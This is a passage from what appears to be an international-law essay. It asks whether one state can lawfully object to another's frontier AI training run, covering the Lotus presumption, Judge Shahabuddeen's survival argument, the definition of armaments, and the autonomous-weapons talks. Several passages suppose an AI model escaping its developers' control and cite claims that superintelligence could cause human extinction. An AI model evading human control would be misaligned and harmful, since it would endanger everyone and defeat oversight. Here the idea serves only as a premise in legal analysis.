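The international lawyer Anne Peters also criticised the Court's reliance on *Lotus* in her 2011 comment "Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?". She thought that treating the declaration as an exercise of leftover freedom was the wrong way to deal with a territorial conflict. The case supports her in two ways. The 1927 judges presumed in favour of the independence of states, but the main dispute between governments was whether Kosovo was a state at all. Any freedom Kosovo's leaders had was also a loss to Serbia, whose territory they were claiming, so it is hard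 to see why the presumption should favour them.

A can avoid the first problem because it is clearly a state, but it can avoid the second only partly. A's training run takes no territory from B. If the model is dangerous enough, though, A's freedom to build it also leaves B worse off.

### Decisions since Kosovo

*Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023) describes a century of relative neglect of *Lotus* by the International Court of Justice, followed by two endorsements from other tribunals within about a year. One came from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2019, in the *Norstar* case between Panama and Italy, and the other from the arbitrators in *Enrica Lexie*. Both disputes were about which state may apply its law to events involving a foreign ship, so they are poor evidence for the wider principle.

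The climate opinion of July 2025 does not settle the matter either. The General Assembly had asked what obligations states have to protect the climate, so the judges did not need to choose a default. Their conclusion that states owe climate duties even outside the climate treaties is further evidence against the consent theory, but it is compatible with the accuser's burden because the judges identified those duties. A year after the opinion, Serdy still treated the 2002 remark as the nearest thing to a repudiation of *Lotus*.

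### When the search finds nothing

That leaves the gap-filling rule, which the Court has never clearly adopted or rejected. The main argument for it is practical. Vöhringer, drawing on the legal scholar An Hertogen, gives the example of an unexpected pandemic. If states needed authorisation for everything they did, a government would have to wait for an international rule allowing it to respond, and no world government could act in its place. States would never accept such a system, nor would it be a good one.

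This is a convincing argument against requiring authorisation for everything, but B could argue more narrowly that states may generally do as they like, except that certain very dangerous activities require authorisation. A government could then fight a pandemic without authorisation, but would need it to train a sufficiently dangerous model.

Vöhringer considers the objection that the modern law of jurisdiction contradicts *Lotus* because a state now needs a recognised basis for applying its law to events abroad. He replies that requiring authorisation for an act is logically the same as prohibiting it without authorisation. The standard American summary of foreign relations law has switched from one wording to the other and back without explanation. The law of jurisdiction therefore contains a broad prohibition with exceptions, and *Lotus* has always allowed for prohibitions.

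The logic is sound, but it makes the presumption less useful to A than it first appears. As on Wani's reading, B can fully accept *Lotus* and still argue that dangerous AI needs authorisation, if B has evidence of such a rule.

In this form, the accuser's burden has survived judges' criticisms of *Lotus*. Bedjaoui, Simma and the three judges in *Arrest Warrant* all objected to inferring freedom to act from the law's silence, but none suggested that a court could find a state in breach without saying what it had breached. "Burden" is slightly misleading. Lawyers usually have to prove facts, but the Court held in its 1974 judgment on Icelandic fisheries that neither side has to prove the law, because the judges are supposed to know it. They can find a prohibition that B's lawyers missed, but they can't rule against A if neither they nor B's lawyers have found one.

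For B's immediate purposes, it hardly matters whether international law permits whatever it does not prohibit or leaves the question open. A countermeasure requires an earlier breach, and the absence of a rule is not a breach. The Lotus presumption would matter more if the General Assembly asked the Court whether states may lawfully train frontier models. If the Court applied the presumption and found no prohibition, it would have to answer yes, and governments building the models would quote that answer for decades. Without the presumption, it could say, as it did in 1996, that it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

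## Does the presumption cover conduct that could destroy humanity?

Vöhringer's pandemic example shows that states could not function if they needed permission for everything, but it leaves open whether they need permission for an act that might kill everyone. In his 1996 dissent on nuclear weapons, Judge Shahabuddeen of Guyana argued that the *Lotus* presumption does not extend to such acts. If he was right, and if training a frontier model can be such an act, B could win without finding any rule about AI.

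### The argument from survival

Judge Shahabuddeen begins by quoting Ibn Khaldûn, a fourteenth-century North African historian who thought that laws rest on the effort to preserve civilization. The judge thinks international law has the same ultimate purpose. He adds that states have rights and obligations only as long as there are states, and that "a world without people is a world without States".

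He finds the same idea in the UN Charter, whose preamble includes the aim of saving "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". The drafters did not promise that mankind would continue, but he thinks they assumed it. The Charter established the Court, so the Court could hardly hold that international law lets a state do something that might end mankind.

Shahabuddeen offered the Court four ways to reach this result:

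- An act that could wipe out mankind would also wipe out neutral states. It therefore cannot count as self-defence, and the Charter's ban on force covers it.
- The Charter presupposes that mankind survives, so it implicitly prohibits any act inconsistent with that.
- Sovereignty never included a right to do such a thing. States are sovereign alongside one another, and none can have a right to destroy the arrangement that gives it rights.
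- *Lotus* was about something much smaller. Whichever way the judges had ruled on the collision, states would have gone on living side by side. A later court can therefore require authorisation for acts that could end the society of states, without deciding whether the presumption holds elsewhere.

In a footnote, he compares the opposite view to the advice that royal judges gave King Cambyses of Persia, who wanted to marry his sister. According to Herodotus, they found no law that allowed the marriage, but they did find one that allowed the king to do as he pleased.

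B cannot rely on the argument about self-defence, because A has not used force against anybody. The argument about sovereignty looks more promising, because Vöhringer reports that writers increasingly treat sovereignty as conferred by international law rather than existing before it. He quotes the standard English treatise, *Oppenheim's International Law*, for the view that a state's freedom derives from a legal right and not from "an assertion of unlimited will". If international law confers that freedom, it can confer a limited one.

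But this shows only that A has no *right* to endanger mankind, and A needs only a liberty. Kolb (2025) applies the distinction between weak and strong permissions to the *Lotus* principle. In those terms, A lacks a strong permission (an entitlement) but still has a weak one (the absence of a ban), so B still cannot complain of a breach.

Shahabuddeen closes this gap by saying that, at least in a case of this kind, a state acts unlawfully unless international law authorises its conduct. As in the law of jurisdiction, B can restate this requirement as a prohibitive rule that no state may do what could destroy mankind unless international law authorises it. A can then fairly ask where this rule comes from.

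In his dissent, the judge bases his answer on the Charter's assumption and on three changes since 1927. States have restricted the use of force, they have come to depend on one another and cooperate much more, and a few of them have acquired the means to destroy all the rest. He thinks his predecessors would probably have qualified their statement if anyone had raised that last possibility. He is probably right, but what they would have said is not a source of law.

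An assumption isn't automatically a rule. Everyone who signs a lease assumes that the building will still be standing next year, but that assumption alone doesn't mean a tenant breaks the lease by smoking in bed and risking a fire. Courts do, however, read unwritten terms into a contract when it would be pointless without them, and a term forbidding the parties to exterminate one another would almost certainly qualify. It is hard to believe that international law leaves a state free to destroy mankind on purpose. The difficult cases are those in which a state only risks doing so.

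### Freedom among neighbours

The 1927 judgment may itself limit the presumption. It describes international law as regulating relations between "co-existing independent communities", a phrase Shahabuddeen relied on. An Hertogen relied on it more heavily in 2015, defending the judgment but rejecting the principle lawyers have drawn from it. Hertogen argues that the majority gave international law two goals, coexistence and cooperation, and that a freedom to do whatever the law does not explicitly prohibit secures neither. On this view, each state's sovereignty is limited from the start because other states are equally sovereign.

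This would help B in one respect, because B would have to show only that it cannot continue as an independent state if A is free to build its model, not that the model might kill everyone. A model that let A dictate terms to B might meet that standard even if it never hurt anyone.

But a large enough army can do the same, and in *Nicaragua* the Court recognised no limits on armies except those a state has accepted. Hertogen also concedes that it is far harder to identify the precise limits of sovereignty than to say that it has some. Hertogen's extra criterion, locality, is for resolving conflicting claims of jurisdiction, and it would need a good deal of work before anyone could use it to decide how much danger one state must tolerate from another.

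### Must a ban name the weapon?

In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996), the judge imagined a newly invented ray that could incinerate every living thing within 100 miles. He thought it would be ridiculous to wait for a conference, a treaty and ratifications before calling its use in war illegal. He also argued that if states may do whatever no treaty expressly forbids, then firing warheads full of lethal germs at a city was lawful until treaties prohibited germ warfare, a conclusion he found impossible to believe.

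These examples work well against the view that a prohibition must name the thing it prohibits, but less well against the *Lotus* presumption. The ray is illegal because humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so Weeramantry is applying a prohibitive rule, though a very general one. He himself notes that the nuclear powers had accepted the principles of humanitarian law, so those principles applied to them even under *Lotus*.

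Humanitarian law governs how states fight, but A is training a model in peacetime, so B would need some other general rule. One of Weeramantry's arguments even helps A. To keep *Lotus* out of the law of war, he insisted that the judges had formulated their principle entirely within the law of peace, which is the law that applies to A's training run.

His observation that *Lotus* implies respect for the sovereignty of other states helps B more. Radiation from a nuclear war would spread to countries that took no part in it and never consented to the intrusion. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might also spread beyond the country that built it.

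### How much weight can the dissents bear?

Only Weeramantry and Judge Koroma of Sierra Leone joined Shahabuddeen in voting against the finding that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, but they had more support on the use of the weapons. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* points out that the even split on the main finding is misleading, because three of the six dissenting judges opposed it for not going far enough. If we add those three to the seven who voted for it, ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons was at least generally unlawful.

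But those seven relied on the law of armed conflict, not on an exception to *Lotus*. They also accepted the fact on which the exception depends. The International Court of Justice found that nuclear weapons have the "potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but still held that no rule makes the legality of any weapon depend on authorisation. This weakens B more than Shahabuddeen's being in the minority does, because the Court kept the ordinary default even for a technology it believed could end civilization.

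B can reply that the Court also declined to say that a state may use these weapons to save itself, which would be hard to explain if the scale of the danger made no difference. The Court was looking for a prohibition, so its reasoning also allows for one implied in the Charter. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the Court did not rule out, which is much weaker support than something the Court said.

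### From using a weapon to having one

Both dissenters limited their arguments in ways that help A's case, and neither held that a state breaks the law by building something dangerous. Weeramantry stated that his opinion did not deal with possessing, assembling or testing nuclear weapons, and he and Shahabuddeen both agreed with the governments that read the armaments statement as covering only possession.

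To get around this, B has to ask why use should matter so much. A warhead in a silo kills nobody unless someone launches it or there is a serious accident. Shahabuddeen's concern was "the risk of annihilation", which he thought was present whenever a state used a nuclear weapon, even against a lone submarine, because one explosion could set off a chain of others. B's reply is sound if developers can lose control of an AI model while training or testing it, because building the model would then create the same kind of risk as firing a warhead.

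The history of nuclear arsenals is a bigger obstacle to the argument that a threat to human survival is enough to make a capability illegal. In 1978 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus that existing nuclear arsenals were "more than sufficient to destroy all life on earth", but it did not declare them illegal. Shahabuddeen cites the statement as evidence of how the international community sees the weapons. Yet the nuclear-armed states kept their arsenals, other governments went on negotiating with them about reductions, and no international court has found possession unlawful.

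Judges have been silent on possession because no court has had to rule on it, but that does not explain why governments have also been silent.

B does better to argue that governments put up with the arsenals for a reason that does not carry over to AI. Some states told the Court that the purpose of having nuclear weapons is to make sure nobody ever uses them. They may have been too optimistic, but the argument at least makes sense for a weapon that waits for orders. It makes no sense for a model that its own developers cannot control. (A will of course say that it can control its model, and then the dispute is about engineering.)

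The judges also knew much about the effects of nuclear weapons from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of tests. Shahabuddeen could call his conclusion about those effects "a finding of fact" and deny that it was speculative. B has no comparable record to show a court. Still, nobody has observed a war fought with thousands of warheads. Weeramantry remarked that we can learn very little about many explosions in quick succession from two isolated bombs dropped three days apart, and he turned to scientific studies for the global effects. Judges can accept a forecast of something that has never happened if they have good reason to trust it.

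### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the border between France and Switzerland, went to court because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had studied the possibility and found no danger. If international law forbade whatever might destroy humanity, and each state decided for itself what that included, a government that shared the opponents' fear could have treated France and Switzerland as wrongdoers.

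Shahabuddeen's test requires evidence that the international community considers a weapon capable of annihilating mankind. Neither the weapon's actual capability nor one state's fear of it is enough. He applied this requirement strictly. Although he allowed that biological and chemical weapons might also have this capability, he left them aside because nobody had presented evidence that the international community saw them that way.

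The test is easier to meet than the test for custom, because B would have to prove only that states recognise the danger and find the activity unacceptable, not that they feel legally bound to avoid it. Its weakness is that governments may take years to recognise a new danger, and they might not have that long with a danger of this sort.

B would usually still have to make the first judgment, because there may be no court with jurisdiction over A. B would do so at its own risk, as with any countermeasure.

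### What B would have to prove about AI

B would need evidence that building the model is itself dangerous, apart from anything A might later do with it. Barnett and Scher (2025) make about as strong a claim of this kind as B could ask for in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence in the near term, the default outcome is loss of control, probably followed by human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

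If they are right, nobody has to misuse the system for it to kill everyone. But A can answer that the claim is about superintelligence and that its next model will not be superintelligent. B would then have to show that this training run might produce a superintelligence, or might start a process that A could not stop. Barnett and Scher also warn of misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. These dangers are serious but depend much more on what people do with AI, so they help B less to show that building it is itself the dangerous act.

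Shahabuddeen wrote of "a clear and palpable risk" but gave no figure for how likely the disaster must be. Courts should not require certainty, because they could then act only when it was too late. Nor should they count any chance above zero, since on that standard a court might have had to close the collider.

Calculating expected deaths does not settle whether a risk of extinction is tolerable. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which almost anyone would call intolerable. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, and governments tolerate many lawful activities that kill more people than that. Extinction would also be worse than the deaths alone, because there would be no future generations. A reasonable state would stop at some probability between these two, but states have not agreed where.

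State A might argue that it needs the model to survive, because a hostile rival will otherwise build one first. The majority in the 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion gave weight to a state's survival, and left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. But the model would not save A if it destroyed humanity, so this plea works only if A can show that its own project reduces the overall danger.

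Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Barnett and Scher say many experts share their concerns about loss of control, though they accept that there may be no consensus on the need for a halt. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk.

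The *Lotus* presumption cannot resolve this factual disagreement. B alleges the danger, so B would ordinarily have to prove it. Even if the exception required A to produce an authorisation, B would first have to show that the training run could destroy mankind. A judge who heard qualified scientists on both sides might well decide that B had not shown this.

That result is uncomfortable because if half the engineers who inspected a bridge expected it to collapse, we would close it without waiting for the other half to agree. A legal duty of precaution might require something similar of A, but B would need a basis for that duty other than the argument from survival.

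Under Shahabuddeen's test, expert opinion matters mainly through its influence on governments. He could cite the nuclear powers' own words, including a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged that nuclear war would be devastating for all mankind. B has less evidence of this kind. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or call the training of such models unacceptable. B's case would be much stronger if A's own government had done either.

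## Is frontier AI an armament, and does any treaty limit it?

A's lawyers would probably want to avoid arguing in court about whether their model could kill everyone. They might be able to do so by relying on the armaments statement in paragraph 269 of *Nicaragua*, under which only rules that A has accepted can limit its level of armaments. But first they would have to show that a frontier model is an armament. B's simplest reply would be to find a limit on AI that A has accepted, since that limit would bind A whether or not the model is an armament.

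### What makes something an armament?

The Court did not define "armaments" in 1986, because nobody doubted that Nicaragua's tanks and rifles qualified. AI is harder to classify. Suppose a company in state A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to accountants, programmers and hospitals. A's defence ministry licenses the model, connects it to drone footage and trains it further to suggest targets, which officers approve or reject. Later the ministry puts the same software into armed drones that find and attack targets on their own.

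The drones are armaments by any definition. The company's model is hard to describe as one, because although it may be very useful to an army, lorries and spreadsheets are also useful to armies and are not armaments. The targeting software probably counts as an armament, or at least as military equipment, because the ministry modified it for fighting and has no other use for it.

States have drawn similar lines before, mostly based on what a thing is for. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine is a chemical weapon if a state means to gas soldiers with it, but not if a waterworks buys it to disinfect drinking water in a quantity plausible for that purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their export controls, has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Software belongs on the munitions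 list if it was specially designed or modified for military equipment. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule treated weights as dual-use technology, not as munitions. In May the United States announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

The test of purpose works better for chlorine than for AI. To make a weapon out of chlorine, a state needs shells and a filling plant, which inspectors might notice. A model that is good at finding flaws in software might need little more than new instructions to attack B's power grid, so B may reasonably think A's present intentions matter little. But if we classified things by what they could do, airliners and fertiliser plants would be armaments too. B should also hesitate before calling A's model a weapon, because if everyone accepts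 that label, A can invoke the armaments statement.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions offers another way to decide what counts as an armament. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. About 175 states are parties, including China and Russia. The United States is not a party, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

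"Means or method" is broader than "weapon", so the ministry's targeting software very likely needs a review. The duty to review it arises when the ministry starts studying or developing the software. It doesn't arise when the company trains its general-purpose model, because no state is then working on a means of warfare. If the ministry had commissioned the training run to get a targeting system, the duty would arise before the run began.

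Article 36 is therefore one of the few binding rules that apply at the building stage, but it requires only a legal assessment. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, a state has to consider a weapon's normal, expected use, but not every way someone might misuse it. If A's lawyers conclude that the army could use the software lawfully, A may build as much of it as it likes. A doesn't have to publish the assessment, so B may never learn what the lawyers concluded or whether they made one.

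If A's own lawyers review the software and find that nobody can predict what it will attack, A may not use it in its current form. But Article 36 doesn't order A to stop working on it, and A might argue that it needs to keep working on the software to make it lawful to use.

### A definition from Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties have been meeting about autonomous weapons since 2014 (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026). On 4 September 2026 their expert group agreed on a description of such a weapon, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The description covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select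 and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator.

The company's model does not meet this description, however capable it is, because it has no weapon to operate with. The ministry's targeting software, combined with the guns it is used with, comes closer. Officers approve each strike, but the combination may already qualify if the ministry can switch off this human intervention, because the description depends on what the system is *capable* of doing.

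Sari worries that the agreed wording is too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This would have excluded, for example, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without the data. The group's chair said that the new phrase has the same meaning. According to the EJIL: Talk! analysis, this is doubtful because modern armies connect sensors, analysis software and weapons in networks whose parts change roles with the situation, so nobody can list in advance which parts belong to the weapon system. An asset that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need an Article 36 review merely because it could contribute to a targeting decision.

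This is the best textual argument for applying the law of weapons to a general-purpose model. If the ministry uses the company's model to sort drone images and sends the results to an autonomous gun, the model may be a component of a weapon system. But it becomes a component only when the ministry connects it to that system, after the company has trained it. The description was also written for one set of talks, and we can't assume that the judges in 1986 used "armaments" in the same sense.

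Other definitions also begin with a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The expert group's chair had earlier proposed a similar definition, using the words "select and engage". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues at the September 2025 session. Adding it arguably narrows the class, since a system that chooses among targets people have already identified would meet the Red Cross definition but perhaps not the expert group's. The addition makes no difference to a model in a data centre with no weapon attached.

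### What each label costs the builder

If A declares that its model is an armament, it can cite paragraph 269, but the label has disadvantages. If A is a party to the Additional Protocol, it must review the model's legality. World trade law allows a country to restrict trade in arms to protect its essential security interests, so B will find it easier to defend an embargo on A's AI industry. If war breaks out, B will also find it easier to argue that A's data centres are military targets. The label may also contradict A's earlier public statements that the project was for civilian purposes, such as curing diseases.

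If the model is not an armament, A must rely instead on the *Lotus* presumption and on the freedom over domestic policy that the Court recognised in paragraph 258, and it gives up the argument that no limit can bind it without its acceptance. The freedom in paragraph 258 lasts only as long as A violates no obligation.

That argument makes little difference if the word "otherwise" in paragraph 269 includes ordinary custom, as it probably does. B then needs a prohibitive rule whether or not A calls frontier AI an armament, and a customary rule is enough.

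A's lawyers can argue both that the model is civilian and breaks no rule, and that even if it is an armament, A has accepted no limit on it. B has to answer both arguments, and the easiest way is to cite a rule that A has accepted.

### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to a general treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention is legally binding in form, and countries outside Europe can join.

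The Council of Europe's AI convention could not have been in force in December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's own members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It takes effect at least three months after the fifth, so even if several governments had ratified it in November, that would have been too late.

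Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. But a training run seems unlikely to defeat the object of this convention, because its drafters left so much out.

Suppose that the convention were in force and that A had joined it. A could escape it in several ways:

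- Matters of national defence are outside its scope altogether. If A calls its model an armament, it therefore gains an exemption here as well as the protection of paragraph 269.
- A need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law.
- Research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use are exempt, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
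- The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same obligations or to take "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption is the important one for a company's training run, but B has a decent argument that it doesn't apply if a model might escape its developers' control during training or testing. The testing would then surely have the potential to interfere with human rights, beginning with the right to life.

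Even if B is right, A's obligations would be limited. A would have to assess, document and mitigate the risks and, where appropriate, require testing before the model's first use. Under Article 16, each party must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on "certain *uses*" of AI, but the article doesn't require it to consider banning the creation of a model.

The European Union's declaration on ratifying points the same way. It said that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them, and that it would do so through its own AI Act. A company that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory does none of these things. (The AI Act does impose duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but as European law, and it doesn't apply to AI that is exclusively for military,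 defence or national security purposes.)

### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva negotiation probably had the best chance of producing a binding limit on military AI. The negotiating group's mandate, agreed in 2023, was to formulate elements of "an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind. The group met formally for thirty days over three years.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 came close to limiting what states may build. In it, the group provisionally agreed that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. States could still keep a minimum number for training and for developing defences. The draft would also require designers and developers to take its prohibitions into account.

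If this became a treaty, A's drones would be unlawful to make as soon as it was clear that they could not tell soldiers from civilians. But the clause covers only weapons that are incapable of lawful use, so A could make any number of autonomous weapons that work well. The clause doesn't cover general-purpose models. The draft also wasn't binding, and it included the usual warning that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

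States weakened the text before approving the final report in September 2026. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays one in the *Washington Post* (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*), American and Russian diplomats pushed for large cuts on the last day. The meeting was closed to civil society observers, the UN's cameras were off, and each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers. The cuts removed requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, that their users take ethics into account, and that a human review AI-selected targets before an attack.

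The participants disagreed about how much was left. At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Dutch chair called the result monumental. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but still thought the text a solid basis for a treaty. Russia welcomed the report and saw no convincing case for new restrictions, since existing law already applied. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

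Without these statements, B might present the September text as evidence of custom. The states that agreed to the text had not decided whether it would ever become law, and some said it should not.

The next step was the CCW's review conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting one or open to negotiating one. The CCW works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers stopped the push.

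*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of negotiations. The original proposal, which a clear majority of states had backed earlier in the week, was to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol. By about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the diplomats had replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the second.

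The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds anyone. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. Løvold called it a non-committal process in which either Russia or the United States can veto binding rules. Both descriptions may be accurate, because agreeing on wording can be useful even without a treaty. Løvold's matters more for our question, because A has not accepted a limit by agreeing to discuss one.

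Even if the conference had succeeded, A could have stayed out of any new protocol, because a state that belongs to the CCW is bound only by the protocols it separately accepts. A new protocol might also have placed few limits on building. An earlier CCW protocol, adopted in 1995 before any army had used blinding lasers in quantity, forbids its parties to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but does not ban making them.

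I don't think B could use the 98 governments to persuade a court that the world already rejects autonomous weapons. Most of those governments want a treaty, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice treated repeated calls for a nuclear convention as a sign that a ban did not yet exist.

### Resolutions, panels and declarations

The UN General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI. In December 2024 it passed resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour. A year later the United States voted against its successor. These resolutions are recommendations, so the Assembly can set up consultations and urge states to hurry but can't force them to. The Pact for the Future, a declaration that world leaders adopted in 2024, called on the expert group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, as the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the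 Conference on Disarmament noted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for the consultations under resolution 79/62. The group finished in September 2026.

The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, 78/265 of March 2024, which passed without a vote. It called on states to stop using AI systems that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law, and it excluded military AI. Because that call concerns the use of AI and not its training, State A could consistently support such a resolution while carrying out a large training run.

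In August 2025 the Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The panel's reports summarise evidence and are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly planned Dialogue meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, each ending in a summary by the co-chairs. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can create an obligation.

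The panel could still help B indirectly. Shahabuddeen's test for acts that threaten humanity requires evidence that the international community recognises the danger. If the panel concluded that training a certain kind of model risked extinction, and governments endorsed that conclusion in the Assembly, B would have better evidence than the Bletchley Declaration. The finding would still not be a prohibition, and A's government might have voted against endorsing it.

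The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states undertake to review the legality of their systems, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike most of the UN texts, the declaration covers the development of military AI as well as its use, but it sets no limit on how powerful a system may be. Its drafters also stated that it is not legally binding. If A endorsed it and then skipped the tests, B could embarrass A but could not take countermeasures on that ground.

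### Treaties that ban what a model might make

Some treaties that bind nearly every country limit AI without mentioning it, because they prohibit particular results regardless of the tools used. The most important is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". A pathogen designed by an AI system is therefore as illegal as one from an ordinary laboratory. The ban covers development, so if A's army asks a model to design a pathogen for use as a weapon, A may be in breach before anyone has produced it.

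It doesn't follow that the model is illegal. A model that could design a plague is no more a biological agent than a microbiology textbook is, and it has many peaceful uses. The same reasoning applies to the Chemical Weapons Convention and, for states that promised not to make nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. State A could use its model to breach any of these treaties, but having a model with that capability is not itself a breach.

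B has a better argument under Article IV of the biological convention, which requires each party to take any necessary measures to prevent people on its territory from developing or producing these weapons. Suppose a company in A sells a model that will guide any customer through making one, and A's government knows and does nothing. B could plausibly say that A has failed to take a necessary measure and so breached a rule it accepted. But the obvious remedy is to make the company add safeguards or restrict its customers, not to prohibit the training run. The argument supports prohibiting training only if no safeguard could work, for instance because the company intends to publish the model for anyone to download and modify.

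The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime comes closer than any other treaty to regulating the production of software. The United States has joined it, but China and Russia have not. Its parties must make it a crime to produce or sell a computer program designed or adapted *primarily* for offences such as hacking, intending it to be used for them. The word "primarily" excludes a general-purpose model, even one that is very good at hacking. The drafters wanted to protect people who make security tools, and the same wording protects frontier developers.

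### Would the United States or China accept a limit?

Because a treaty limit requires consent, what the two leading AI powers have said about binding rules matters a great deal.

In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the scientific panel's members, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against. In November, according to JURIST, the American delegation in Geneva favoured voluntary norms for autonomous weapons over treaty prohibitions.

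The United States may even be loosening the rules it wrote for itself. Xinhua reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. 谭 notes that the government had not published a new version by late September. A domestic directive creates no obligation to other states, but B might have cited this one as a sign of what the United States thought responsible.

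The United States is more willing to discuss what AI might produce. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. That would strengthen a limit the United States accepted fifty years ago without limiting the models themselves.

China speaks much more favourably of international rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan for the global governance of AI and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026 its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW, and hoped for a new mandate acceptable to all (United Nations). None of this committed China to a limit on training models, and China could block any mandate that had to be acceptable to all.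 At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding set of principles, but China and the United States both declined.

The United States and China have agreed on limits to the use of AI but not to its development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China drew the same distinction in the 2018 autonomous weapons talks, when it supported a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but said the ban should not extend to developing them. Even if every state accepted China's proposal, A could finish and store its drones, and its company could go on training models.

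## Do general duties forbid what no treaty names?

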